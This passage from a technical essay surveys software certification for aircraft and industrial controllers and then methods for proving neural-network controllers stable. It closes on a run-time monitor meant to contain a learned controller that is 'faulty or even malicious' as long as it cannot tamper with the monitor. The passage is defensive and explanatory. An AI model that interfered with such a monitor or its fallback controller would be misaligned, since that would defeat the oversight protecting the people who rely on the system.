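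Unlike the FAA, commercial assessors certify individual components under IEC 61508. A manufacturer can buy a sensor or programmable controller certified for use up to SIL 3, but whoever combines such components still has to show that the complete safety function meets its target.

### A target rate without a measured rate

Both standards start from a tolerable rate of failure, but the evidence they require for software concerns its correctness and how it was developed. In DO-178C, the tolerable rate falls by a factor of 100 from Level B to Level A, and the developer must meet two more objectives and add 12 more independent checks. In IEC 61508, each step up in safety integrity level (SIL) cuts the rate tenfold, and some software techniques change from "recommended" to "highly recommended". Neither standard includes a calculation linking the additional work to the lower rate.

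Testing can't show that software meets the strictest failure-rate targets. To be 95 per cent confident that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it without a failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

Holloway and Graydon found that everything Level A adds to Level B is there to increase confidence that the software is correct. Rushby describes a way to turn such confidence into a failure rate, which the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood and others proposed. Call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfect software differs from correct software, which only has to meet its written requirements. The stall protection with "or" in place of "and" is correct but not perfect. Since perfect software never fails,

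P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(software fails, if imperfect)

Suppose the software in a nuclear reactor's shutdown system is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. According to Rushby, nuclear regulators set the probability that the software is imperfect to 1. The developer then has to demonstrate the failure rate by testing alone, which takes about 3,000 random tests in a row without a failure for 95 per cent confidence. If regulators accepted that careful development had cut the probability of imperfection to one in ten, about 300 tests would be enough.

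Aircraft certification instead assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the second factor is 1. For Level A, the objectives of DO-178C alone would then have to justify odds of a billion to one that the software is perfect, and Rushby doubts that they do.

The formula shows how evidence of correctness could support a low failure rate, but someone still has to judge how probable perfection is. It also shows why errors in requirements are so damaging to the argument, since checking code against a wrong requirement makes the software more likely to be correct but no more likely to be perfect.

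### Standards and safety cases

A developer can instead argue for a system's safety directly, in a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear engineers developed the structured form from the late 1970s, when they had to account for computers in a reactor's shutdown system. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

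Under a standard, the developer produces a prescribed set of evidence, mostly without a stated reason why it is sufficient. Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found no explanation in DO-178C or its supporting documents of why a group of objectives was enough. This is a problem when a manufacturer wants to use a new technique. DO-178C allows alternatives that achieve the same purpose, but a replacement for MC/DC might test the code thoroughly and still miss the vague requirements or unreachable code that MC/DC can reveal.

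In a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence and has to explain why it is sufficient. For the stall protection, the developer would have to claim that no single failure can push the nose down dangerously. A reviewer could then ask what happens if the left sensor sticks at a high reading. Rushby calls such objections defeaters and recommends that reviewers search for them systematically, much as safety engineers search for hazards.

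A safety case can suit an unusual system better than a general standard does, and it can change as quickly as the technology. But its quality depends on the people who write and review it. Standards draw on a whole industry's experience, and many experts argue over them before publication. Only the system's developers and one regulator may ever read a safety case, and people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. After a British Nimrod military aircraft exploded in flight in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an inquiry found that its safety case was worthless.

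Rushby therefore favours a hybrid in which developers adapt argument templates that many experts have already examined. He suggests writing future editions of DO-178C in this form, so that each objective comes with the reason for it.

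## Evidence on whether certification made controllers safe

Airliner software has a very good safety record under DO-178B, the aviation standard that preceded DO-178C. Rushby wrote in 2011 that investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to software error. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) reported that no accident that destroyed an airliner had been attributed to software error, with more than 22,000 certified jets in service. He called the result comforting and surprising. Both wrote before the two 737 MAX crashes.

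### Whether the 737 MAX is an exception

MCAS did largely what its requirements specified. Anyone who defines a software failure as a departure from requirements can therefore keep the record intact.

The record already depended on that narrow definition. Daniels cites the Warsaw overrun of 1993 as a case of software that correctly implemented unsafe requirements. The accident destroyed the A320 and killed two people, but under the narrow definition it was not a software failure. Rushby's distinction between correct and perfect software implies a broader definition, in which any software that causes a safety failure has failed. By that definition, both MCAS and the Warsaw interlock failed.

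The narrow definition suits an assessment of whether DO-178B achieves its purpose of making code match its requirements, and DO-178B's record on that is excellent. The broad definition suits an assessment of whether certification kept passengers safe, because the FAA certifies whole aircraft. The 737 MAX was certified, so its crashes should be counted in that assessment.

Neither DO-178 nor IEC 61508 can explain the whole history of safe controllers. DO-178 first appeared in 1982, 68 years after Sperry's demonstration in Paris, and IEC 61508 followed in 1998. Governors, early autopilots and many factory loops ran without either standard. Airliners of the 1960s had almost no software to certify, yet the low rate of accidents from their systems became the basis of the 10⁻⁹ limit. Those aircraft had to meet other airworthiness rules, so their record shows only that a fairly low rate was possible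 without a software standard.

### Two readings of the same record

Rushby tried to calculate how much of the safety record could be due to DO-178B. He used the inequality from the previous section, in which the failure rate is at most the probability that the software is imperfect times the failure rate of imperfect software.

One way to fill in the numbers is to assume that the absence of crashes shows Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. If the last factor is set to 1, as in aircraft certification, development under DO-178B must have reduced the probability of imperfection to about 10⁻⁹.

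Failure rates can also be estimated from incidents. In 2008 an Airbus A330 briefly went out of control near Learmonth in Western Australia, seriously injuring people on board, after software that should have filtered out false angle-of-attack readings let some through. Rushby also lists a fuel emergency on an A340 near Amsterdam in 2005 and a case that nearly grounded a fleet of wide-body airliners. The programs involved had flown for far less than a billion hours, so Rushby suggests that recent software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often.

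Manufacturers also test complete systems and whole aircraft extensively, although they claim no credit for this under DO-178B. Rushby considers it plausible that these tests alone keep the failure rate of imperfect software below one failure per 1,000 hours, or 10⁻³ per hour. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by this rate leaves 10⁻⁴ for the probability of imperfection.

| | Starting from crashes | Starting from incidents |
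|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per hour | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Failure rate if the software is imperfect | 1 | 10⁻³ |
| Probability that the software is imperfect | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ |

If the incidents are a better guide than the crash record, DO-178B achieves 100,000 times less than that record suggests, and ordinary testing accounts for much of the safety. Rushby offers these numbers as rough possibilities and does not know which column is closer to the truth.

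The probability of imperfection may be higher than 10⁻⁴. Because the formula is an inequality, the division gives only the lowest probability that fits the other two figures. If imperfect programs failed only once in 100,000 hours, one program in 100 would have to be imperfect to produce the same overall rate. That seems more consistent with history, since several airliner programs have turned out to contain dangerous faults and manufacturers have probably not written tens of thousands of Level A programs.

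The crash-based column also assumes more flight hours than have been recorded. If 22,000 jets each fly 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate 66 million hours a year and take 45 years to reach three billion. No single program has flown on all those jets for that long. Pooling different programs gives their average failure rate, which could hide a program that fails more often than the rest.

### Why testing cannot settle the question

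Engineers could choose between the two columns if they could measure a new program's failure rate directly. If the program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). When λ is 3/n, this is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below 3/n. After a thousand hours, this limit is 3 failures per 1,000 hours. If a hundred copies run for ten years without a failure, the limit is about 3 per ten million hours, which is still 340 times too high for a catastrophic failure condition.

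Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the possible ways around this limit. Their example was a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

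Engineers might instead fix each bug they find and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on 0.08 per cent after they removed six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and estimated that the program would meet the target after 23 removals, but that finding the last of these bugs would take 340,000 years. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures and are left with those that rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

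Having separate teams write versions of the same program does not solve the problem either. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for a century and probably not see a joint failure. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict, because some inputs are difficult for every programmer.

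Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit by asking what a reasonable person should believe. Someone who knows nothing about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Someone who gives it an even chance of running for a million hours after the same test must have thought that nearly as likely before the test began.

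The process that produced the software might justify such a belief. If a development method has produced an ultra-reliable program all n times it was used, and an assessor has no other evidence about it, the probability that the next program will also be ultra-reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next program will not be ultra-reliable. Reducing that chance to Rushby's 10⁻⁴ would take about 10,000 successes, and confirming each one would require the impossible tests.

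*Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the A320, which it had certified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the aviation standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because its writers had no confidence in the available methods.

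Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wanted regulators to admit that confidence in a new system is limited, and then decide openly whether society should accept the risk. They rejected some engineers' defence of the present system, which is that regulators are right not to ask for 10⁻⁹ if nobody can demonstrate it. They also noted that cheap computers now allow much longer simulated tests, although engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that judges the results.

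### What goes wrong

If certification can't be tested by measuring failure rates, the causes of failures offer indirect evidence. Rushby found that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. The weak point seems to be the step of deriving more detailed software requirements from the system requirements that safety engineers write. Daniels reports a similar pattern in Peter Ladkin's compendium of computer-related airline incidents, in most of which the software met its requirements.

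Industrial plants had related problems. Britain's Health and Safety Executive analysed 34 incidents involving control systems, in a booklet called *Out of control* (2003). FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
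| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Checking the design against its specification could have caught at most the five design and implementation errors and perhaps some of the faulty changes, but not the 15 inadequate specifications. The booklet covers only 34 incidents and was written to teach engineers through examples, so its percentages may not hold for control systems in general.

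The study is also not evidence that IEC 61508 failed, because the Executive first published the analysis in 1995, three years before the standard appeared. The standard's rules on hazard analysis and modification do address the two largest causes of the 34 incidents, but the incidents don't show whether those rules reduced such errors.

Few airliner incidents have involved programming errors. DO-178B may have removed these errors, leaving requirements errors as the main remaining cause, or experienced companies may write good code whatever the standard demands. Comparing software developed to different assurance levels could help distinguish these explanations, since software with more assurance should have fewer faults if the assurance caused the improvement.

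In 2003, Andy German published a comparison of Level A and Level B avionics software from the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Analysts checked the software using tools that examine code without running it. According to Daniels, German reported no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between the two levels.

This is a weak test of certification as a whole. Under DO-178B, Level A had only one more objective than Level B, so even an effective standard might produce nearly equal results at the two levels. An anomaly in the code is also not necessarily dangerous. Still, the result counts against the idea that moving from Level B to Level A makes software 100 times safer, as the tolerable failure rates for the two levels would require. Comparing Level A with Level D would be more informative. Daniels proposed doing this by having teams verify the same open-source program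 to different levels and count the defects each team found.

### Whether anyone has shown that standards work

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway asked how to find out whether software safety standards are effective, and concluded that very little is known. They argued that relying on such a standard is an experiment, because developers build the software and learn only later whether it is safe. They called the experiment unplanned because nobody collects the data that would show whether the standard helped.

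Graydon and Holloway quote a researcher who claimed that standards had "lowered accident rates dramatically" in aviation and some other industries. They reply that careful developers may both follow the standard and build safe systems, in which case the developers' care would explain the safety. No one has properly measured the correlation between following a standard and safety, because accidents are rare, companies keep their defect records private, and assessors vary in strictness.

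The effect of certification is hard to measure, partly because a standard could improve safety in several ways. It might catch mistakes in a particular program, teach developers good habits, or keep incompetent companies out of the market. Certifiers can also withhold approval until a developer adopts a safer design. A comparison of defects in certified programs would miss the last two effects, because the worst software would never reach the market.

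Several people at the workshop behind the paper thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Even if they are right, standards may matter a great deal for weaker teams. Certification would then set a minimum requirement for the industry, and other causes would explain the quality of its best work.

### Downer's rival explanation

John Downer, who studies how societies govern dangerous technologies, has proposed what those other causes might be. He argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that the practices behind airliner safety transfer poorly to other technologies, and gives the argument in detail in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017).

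An engineering test is informative only if it resembles real use in the ways that matter, and engineers can't be certain that they know all of these. For example, engineers test whether a jet engine can survive a collision with birds by firing dead birds into it from a cannon, but they still disagree about the number, kind and speed of the birds. Small doubts like these are harmless for most products, but engineers can't justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours unless they are nearly certain that they have overlooked nothing.

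Airliners nevertheless turn out to be about as reliable as their certification predicts. Downer's explanation is that the tests are not the real basis of the prediction. A new airliner closely resembles older ones that have flown for millions of hours, so regulators can in effect read its reliability from theirs. Three practices make this possible:

- **Slow design change.** Manufacturers adopted fly-by-wire controls and composite materials only after decades of military use.
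- **Long service.** Thousands of similar aircraft fly almost continuously, which exposes rare faults that no test programme would find.
- **Investigation.** After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the rectangular windows. Airliner windows have been rounded ever since.

Each practice depends on the others. Lessons from a crash help only if later aircraft are similar enough, and rare faults appear only after similar designs have flown for a very long time.

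Downer's test case is Concorde, a certified airliner that departed radically from earlier designs. The 14 that entered service made about 50,000 flights, and one crashed near Paris in 2000, a rate of 20 fatal accidents per million flights. Airbus's figure for the first generation of jets was 2.45 per million. Downer concludes that regulators were wrong about Concorde's safety.

One crash is too little evidence for that. An aircraft with a true rate of 2.45 fatal crashes per million flights would still have about a 12 per cent chance of at least one in 50,000 flights. But Concorde's certification could not have rested on the kind of service experience that ordinary airliners have.

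The 737 MAX is harder for Downer to explain. It followed the principle of slow design change, as a cautious update of an aircraft that had flown since the 1960s, yet two crashed within five months. Downer could reply that the older 737s' record was no evidence about MCAS, because they did not have it. But then engineers need a way to tell which changes make past experience irrelevant, and Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that no such measure exists for software. A few altered lines of code can completely change what a program does, whereas a slightly thicker beam behaves much like the old one.

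Rushby's explanation of the record overlaps with Downer's. It credits DO-178B, but also thorough accident investigation, slow change, and a small number of companies with long experience. Rushby adds that the largest recent improvement in airline safety came from a new function, enhanced ground proximity warning systems, which alert pilots who are about to fly into terrain. They have largely eliminated a type of accident that used to cause half of all aviation deaths. These systems need software, so a standard that made engineers and regulators willing to trust software may have saved lives in a way that bug counts don't measure.

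### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots while the autopilot was engaged. It diverted to Tampa, and some passengers went to hospital, according to Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

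The suspected part was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which controls surfaces on the tail and wings. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026), an order from the European aviation regulator, calls its malfunction a possible contributing factor. The regulator warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overstress the aircraft's structure. EASA's *PAD 26-050* recounts that the regulator had already issued an emergency order barring version L104 of the computer and requiring version L103+. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* reports that airlines had until 30 November to comply or ground the affected aircraft.

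Certification did not prevent the vulnerability from reaching thousands of airliners. Passengers were protected by the process Downer describes: the incident was survivable, the crew and airline reported it, and the manufacturer traced it to a likely cause within a month.

The size of the fleet helped by exposing rare faults. If 6,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, together they fly 18 million hours. A fault that occurs once in ten million hours, which no affordable test would reveal, then appears about every seven months. This frequency also makes a large fleet dangerous if the first occurrence is a disaster, or if the response to it is too weak to prevent a second, as with the 737 MAX.

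The recall also shows the risk of changing a system that works. The A320 had been in service since 1988, and the remedy was in effect a return to earlier software. Changes after commissioning caused a fifth of the incidents in the British study. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a faulty fix can make software worse by any amount, so a long record of safe operation does not carry over to the next version unless engineers can show that the change is harmless.

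### Standards as a store of lessons

Defenders of certification can accept most of Downer's account and reply that standards record what the industry has learned. An investigation helps one manufacturer immediately, but its competitors and successors need the lesson in writing. Rushby notes that lessons from accidents inform later standards and certifications, and that the committees that write the standards include regulators, manufacturers and other interested parties. For example, the FAA's current advice on crew reactions addresses an assumption that proved wrong on the 737 MAX.

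Certification also lets regulators enforce fixes for faults discovered in service. EASA could order airlines to change thousands of computers within days because an aircraft needs official approval to fly. On this view, both service experience and certification deserve credit for safety.

The reply is persuasive about the system of regulation, but less so about the detailed objectives in the standards. Companies can also record lessons outside the standards. Downer mentions that Boeing collects lessons from service in an internal volume of design criteria, which its engineers consult when they plan a new airliner. A standard can also preserve habits as well as lessons. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that, after two decades, the industry had gathered little hard evidence that the practices recommended in standards such as IEC 61508 worked. Users of IEC 61508 could not even agree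 on what reliability a developer may claim for a system after following the practices for a given SIL. Littlewood and Strigini argued that schemes based on compliance give companies little incentive to find out.

Graydon and Holloway suggest a way to test the defenders' claim. When a committee adds a requirement to address a known problem, such as programs that miss their deadlines, researchers could check whether the problem becomes rarer in software written under the new edition. This would not reveal any new problems that the requirement caused.

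Outsourcing may also be a rougher, unintended test of the standard. Rushby warned in 2011 that manufacturers were outsourcing much of their software to companies that followed the same standard but had no tradition of aviation safety, and were supervising these subcontractors less closely than before. The subcontractors' programs should be about as good as those of the older companies if the standard makes software safe, and worse if experience and close supervision matter more. The companies that could make this comparison do not publish their defect records.

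## Stability proofs for neural-network controllers

The reply to the argument from controllers is that AI systems lack the safeguards that controllers have, and perhaps cannot have them. For stability proofs, the simplest test of this reply is a learned controller. This is a neural network that does the job of an autopilot, but its behaviour comes from training instead of rules written by engineers. Researchers can now prove that some learned controllers are stable. The proofs cover small controlled systems with known equations, and the computation they require can rise steeply with the number of state variables.

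### How training and proof fit together

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers gradually to reduce a penalty that engineers choose. Lyapunov's theorem supplies a suitable penalty because its conditions apply to each state separately. Chang, Roohi and Gao started the current line of work with *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). They trained a controller together with a network that served as its Lyapunov function V, penalised violations of the conditions, and used a solver to look for violations that training had missed.

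Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use a recent version of this loop. Their controllers act every 0.05 seconds, so V has to fall from each step to the next. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The controller network learns to imitate a standard optimal controller, because training from a random start often fails.
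2. The program picks states at random and calculates V at each one and at the state that follows it. If V rises from 3.0 to 3.2, the penalty is 0.2 plus a small margin. If V falls by more than the margin, there is no penalty.
3. The program adjusts V, and later V and the controller together, to reduce the total penalty.
4. During training, the program also searches for counterexamples, states where V fails to fall. It moves sampled states in whichever direction makes the violation worse, then adds the counterexamples it finds to the training data.
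5. A solver checks the whole region. If the check fails, the program adds any new counterexamples and trains the networks again.

In the earlier vehicle example, energy would incur a penalty whenever the vehicle was momentarily at rest away from its target, because energy does not fall there. The function with the additional xy term would incur a penalty only very close to the target, where V is near its minimum and can fall only slightly. Solvers also have trouble near the equilibrium, so many methods exclude a small area around it from the proof.

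The later steps of the loop are essential. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for a cart balancing a pole and for a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) confined to a vertical plane, but stopped before the search for counterexamples. In every run, all the simulated trajectories they sampled reached the target, yet a search still found violations of the Lyapunov conditions. A violation means that V does not prove the controller stable, although it does not show that the controller fails. Skipping the initial training and relying on counterexamples alone worked even worse, because counterexamples accumulated faster than training could remove them.

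### How a solver covers infinitely many states

Many solvers calculate with ranges because testing states one by one can never cover a whole region. Suppose one unit of a network computes 2x − y, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x − y lies between −1 and 2, and the output lies between 0 and 2. The solver passes this range to the next layer and continues until it has a range for the change in V. If that whole range is below zero, V falls at every state in the region.

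The ranges are often wider than they need to be. If x lies between 0 and 1, a solver that treats the two x's in x − x as unrelated gets a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Splitting the region in half narrows the range to −0.5 to 0.5 on each half. Solvers therefore keep splitting until every piece passes, a counterexample appears or time runs out. Halving every state variable's interval once gives 4 pieces for a plant with two state variables and 4,096 for a plant with twelve.

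Rearranging a formula can also help. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example of a quantity that must never be positive. One way of writing it gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5, which is too wide to prove this. An algebraically identical version gives −5 to 0, which completes the proof.

Another method splits the region exactly where units of the network switch on or off. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks built from units like the one above. V is linear within each piece, so its lowest value is at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to prove that V is positive. In the paper's small example, a network with eight such units divides the region into 16 pieces. The solver found violations in ten of them, and these violations guided further training.

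Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that verifying such Lyapunov functions is co-NP-complete. This means a program can quickly check a given counterexample, but no program can quickly settle every case unless P = NP. The result concerns the hardest cases, and the functions that engineers train may be much easier to verify.

### Results for plants with two to twelve state variables

The published results differ in plant size and in what they prove. The next table separates formal proofs, which cover every state in a region, from searches and simulations, which cover only the states they visit.

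| Work | Plant | State variables | Strongest result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum; vehicle following a circular path | 2 | Formal proof that V falls | 1–6 minutes on average, with training |
| Li and colleagues | Four plants, including a pendulum | 2 | Formal proof that V falls | 3–4 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Formal proof that V falls | 21 hours |
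| Li and colleagues | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Formal proof that it stays in a region; search found no violation of the other conditions | 58 hours for the proof |
| Li and colleagues | Two other aircraft models | 6 | Search found no violation | No formal proof |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | Formal proof that flights converge while they stay in a region | 11 minutes, with training |
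| Li and colleagues | Quadrotor | 12 | Simulation only | No formal proof |

Li and colleagues made the two-state proofs much faster. dReal, the solver many earlier researchers used, took between two minutes and almost 11 hours on the same problems and returned no answer for the cart and pole.

The gain did not extend to larger plants. For the six-state quadrotor, Li and colleagues formally verified only a thin band around one level of V. This shows that a drone starting inside the band stays inside, much as a barrier function would, but not that it reaches its target. For the twelve-state quadrotor, more than a million simulated flights all converged, but longer searches often found states that violated the Lyapunov conditions, so the controller's stability remains unproven.

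The two-state results also have gaps. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small area around the equilibrium, so they do not establish asymptotic stability. Li and colleagues also exclude one, but they prove that the system enters it and never leaves, which is enough for most practical purposes. They also report that the controllers of Chang, Roohi and Gao did not always hold the plant still at the target, so the formally checked conditions were set up incorrectly and the claimed guarantee of convergence was invalid.

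Neural networks also do not always give the best proof. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared five kinds of neural Lyapunov function with an ordinary quadratic one, similar to the V in the worked example. Neural functions gave the largest proven region for the pendulum. For the path-following vehicle, the quadratic function's region was on average more than twice as large as that of the best neural one, after the solver had extended the proofs as far as it could.

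Actuator strength affects these results as it does for ordinary controllers. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's pendulum has a motor that can exert 6 newton-metres of torque, about eight times the most that gravity exerts on the pendulum. When Li and colleagues tested a pendulum with two motors of different strengths, the proven region was 2.5 times as large with the stronger one.

All three groups take the plant's equations as given. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also replace the pendulum's continuous motion with steps of 0.05 seconds, so their proof is about an approximation of the pendulum. A designer could ask the solver to cover a range of possible plants, as in the earlier example where the proof held for every a below 2, but the solver would then have to split the range of each uncertain coefficient too. For general-purpose AI, equations for the plant may not exist.

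### The cost of the quadrotor proof

Harapanahalli and colleagues prove a property called contraction instead of finding a Lyapunov function. Contraction means that two flights starting from different states draw closer together, and here the distance between them at least halves every 6.9 units of time. If one flight is the planned route, the drone converges to it. The proven region includes rolls and pitches of up to 22.5°.

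The proof depends on a 10-by-10 matrix whose entries change with the drone's state. The solver calculates a range for each of the 100 entries, then has to show that the condition holds for every matrix within those ranges. Testing each combination of highest and lowest entries would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, or about 10³⁰. Harapanahalli and colleagues use a theorem by Jiří Rohn that needs only one test for each way of assigning a plus or minus sign to the ten state variables, which is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 tests. They also divide the region into 100 pieces, so one pass over the region takes about 100,000 tests, which a desktop computer's graphics card can handle.

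Each additional state variable doubles the number of tests:

| State variables | Tests for each piece of the region |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | About 1 million |
| 40 | About 10¹² |

At a billion tests a second, testing one piece of a plant with 40 state variables would take 18 minutes. Training repeats the tests as the networks change, and the quadrotor needed 10,479 training steps. That many steps would take more than four months for one piece of the larger plant.

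This difficulty comes from one method and is not a general limit on proofs. Standard software finds Lyapunov functions for linear plants with a few hundred state variables without testing such combinations. Proof time also depends heavily on the method and the property being proved. The ten-state quadrotor proof took minutes, while the narrower six-state proof took days. Engineers may be able to divide a large plant into loosely connected parts and verify each one separately.

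The running time is short partly because Harapanahalli and colleagues neither proved that the drone stays in the region where contraction holds nor placed limits on the controller's commands. In their simulations, some flights left the region, although the controller brought them back. Real motors have limits, and the Gripen crashes show what can happen when a design neglects them. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the controller's output a mathematical form that cannot exceed the actuator's limit.

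### How large a network the tools can handle

The number of state variables is different from the size of the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of an annual contest between verification tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the property or produce a counterexample. The 2026 contest had 3,618 problems, including these:

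| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | Lyapunov conditions hold between two levels of V | 80 of 80 settled |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The system stays within its constraints | 12 of 12 settled |
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about which turn to advise | 186 of 186 settled |
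| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to pixels leave the label unchanged | 18 of 18 proved |

Verification tools have improved greatly. When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, a single problem took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Verification tools can thus handle a network with 138 million parameters for some properties. The image classifier's property concerns small changes to one image at a time, and the network's answer does not affect the next image. A stability proof has to cover every state in a region, and each of the controller's actions changes the state it acts from next. Even for image classifiers, the best tool settled only 38 of 60 problems, though many of the 60 were chosen for their difficulty.

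The quadrotor problems are also simpler than they sound. The drone's equations contain sines and cosines, which many tools cannot handle, so the problem set instead uses a small network trained to imitate the equations. A proof about this network applies to the real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

Verification tools have bugs too. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one penalised answer in the main part of the contest, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Tools are penalised for missing counterexamples as well as for wrong verdicts, so a penalised answer is not necessarily a false proof. Vibecheck came second without a penalty, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove the need to trust the tool that found them.

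### Certificates written by language models

With independent checking, proofs can also come from an unreliable source. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes Lyapunov and barrier functions and, if the plant needs one, a controller. Solvers then check the conditions. If the solvers run out of time or cannot handle a condition, the language model writes a proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

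One of their examples has two state variables, x and y, and two control inputs that must stay between −1 and 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a dangerous disc of radius 1 centred on the point (2, 2). The language model proposed the barrier function h = 1 − x² − y² and the control inputs −x/(1 + x²) and −y/(1 + y²). This proposal leaves four conditions to check:

- The inputs stay within their limits. They never exceed 0.5 in either direction.
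- h is not negative at any starting state. Its lowest value there is 0.64.
- h is negative throughout the dangerous disc. The disc's nearest point is 1.83 from the origin, and h is negative beyond a distance of 1.
- h rises wherever it equals zero. The system therefore cannot cross the circle of radius 1 around the origin.

Solvers proved the first three conditions. The last one contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. Lean rejected the language model's first two attempts at a proof because they contained errors. The third attempt succeeded by showing that h rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

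The system solved 81 of 105 problems, compared with 63 when the language model had only one attempt and no feedback. Cao and colleagues also compared it with five earlier methods on the 51 problems that at least one of those methods could handle. The earlier methods solved 19 under their own conditions, which often allowed small numerical errors or excluded the area around the equilibrium. Only 11 of those certificates passed under the exact conditions, while the new system solved 40. Most of the problems are small, and only 25 of the 105 have five or more state variables.

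An engineer can trust the result without trusting the language model, because the model may write the proof but cannot change the statement that Lean checks. As with any such proof, the plant's equations and the list of dangers still have to be right.

These controllers are short formulas rather than trained networks, so the results suggest that some plants don't need a network. They don't show that language models can prove large networks stable. If an AI system can write a simple controller and a proof that it works, engineers can use that controller and avoid the harder problem of verifying a network. This is less useful when the controller has to interpret camera images, because nobody has a short formula for that.

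### Run-time assurance

Another way to avoid verifying the network is to monitor it while it runs. Lui Sha described this approach, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). An unverified controller normally runs the plant. A monitor compares the plant's state with the set of states from which a simpler, verified controller can recover. If the state comes too close to the edge of that set, the monitor switches to the simpler controller.

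Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller was new and complex. The backup controller used control laws from the 747, which had been in service for decades. Rohrs and colleagues had recommended a similar safety net for adaptive controllers.

The unstable plant from the discussion of actuator authority shows how to set the boundary. It obeys x′ = x + u, with u limited to between −2 and 2, and the simple controller can recover from any error below 2. Suppose the monitor checks the state every 0.1 units of time. Between checks, the learned controller could at worst push outwards with u = 2. An error that starts at 1.6 would then grow to 1.98, from which the simple controller can still recover, but one that starts at 1.7 would grow to 2.09, which is beyond the simple controller's limit. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller once the error reaches about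 1.6.

The guarantee holds whatever is inside the learned controller, provided that the learned controller can affect the plant only through u and cannot interfere with the monitor. It could have 275 parameters or 138 million, and it could be faulty or even malicious. The monitor and the simple controller still need verification, but both can be small.

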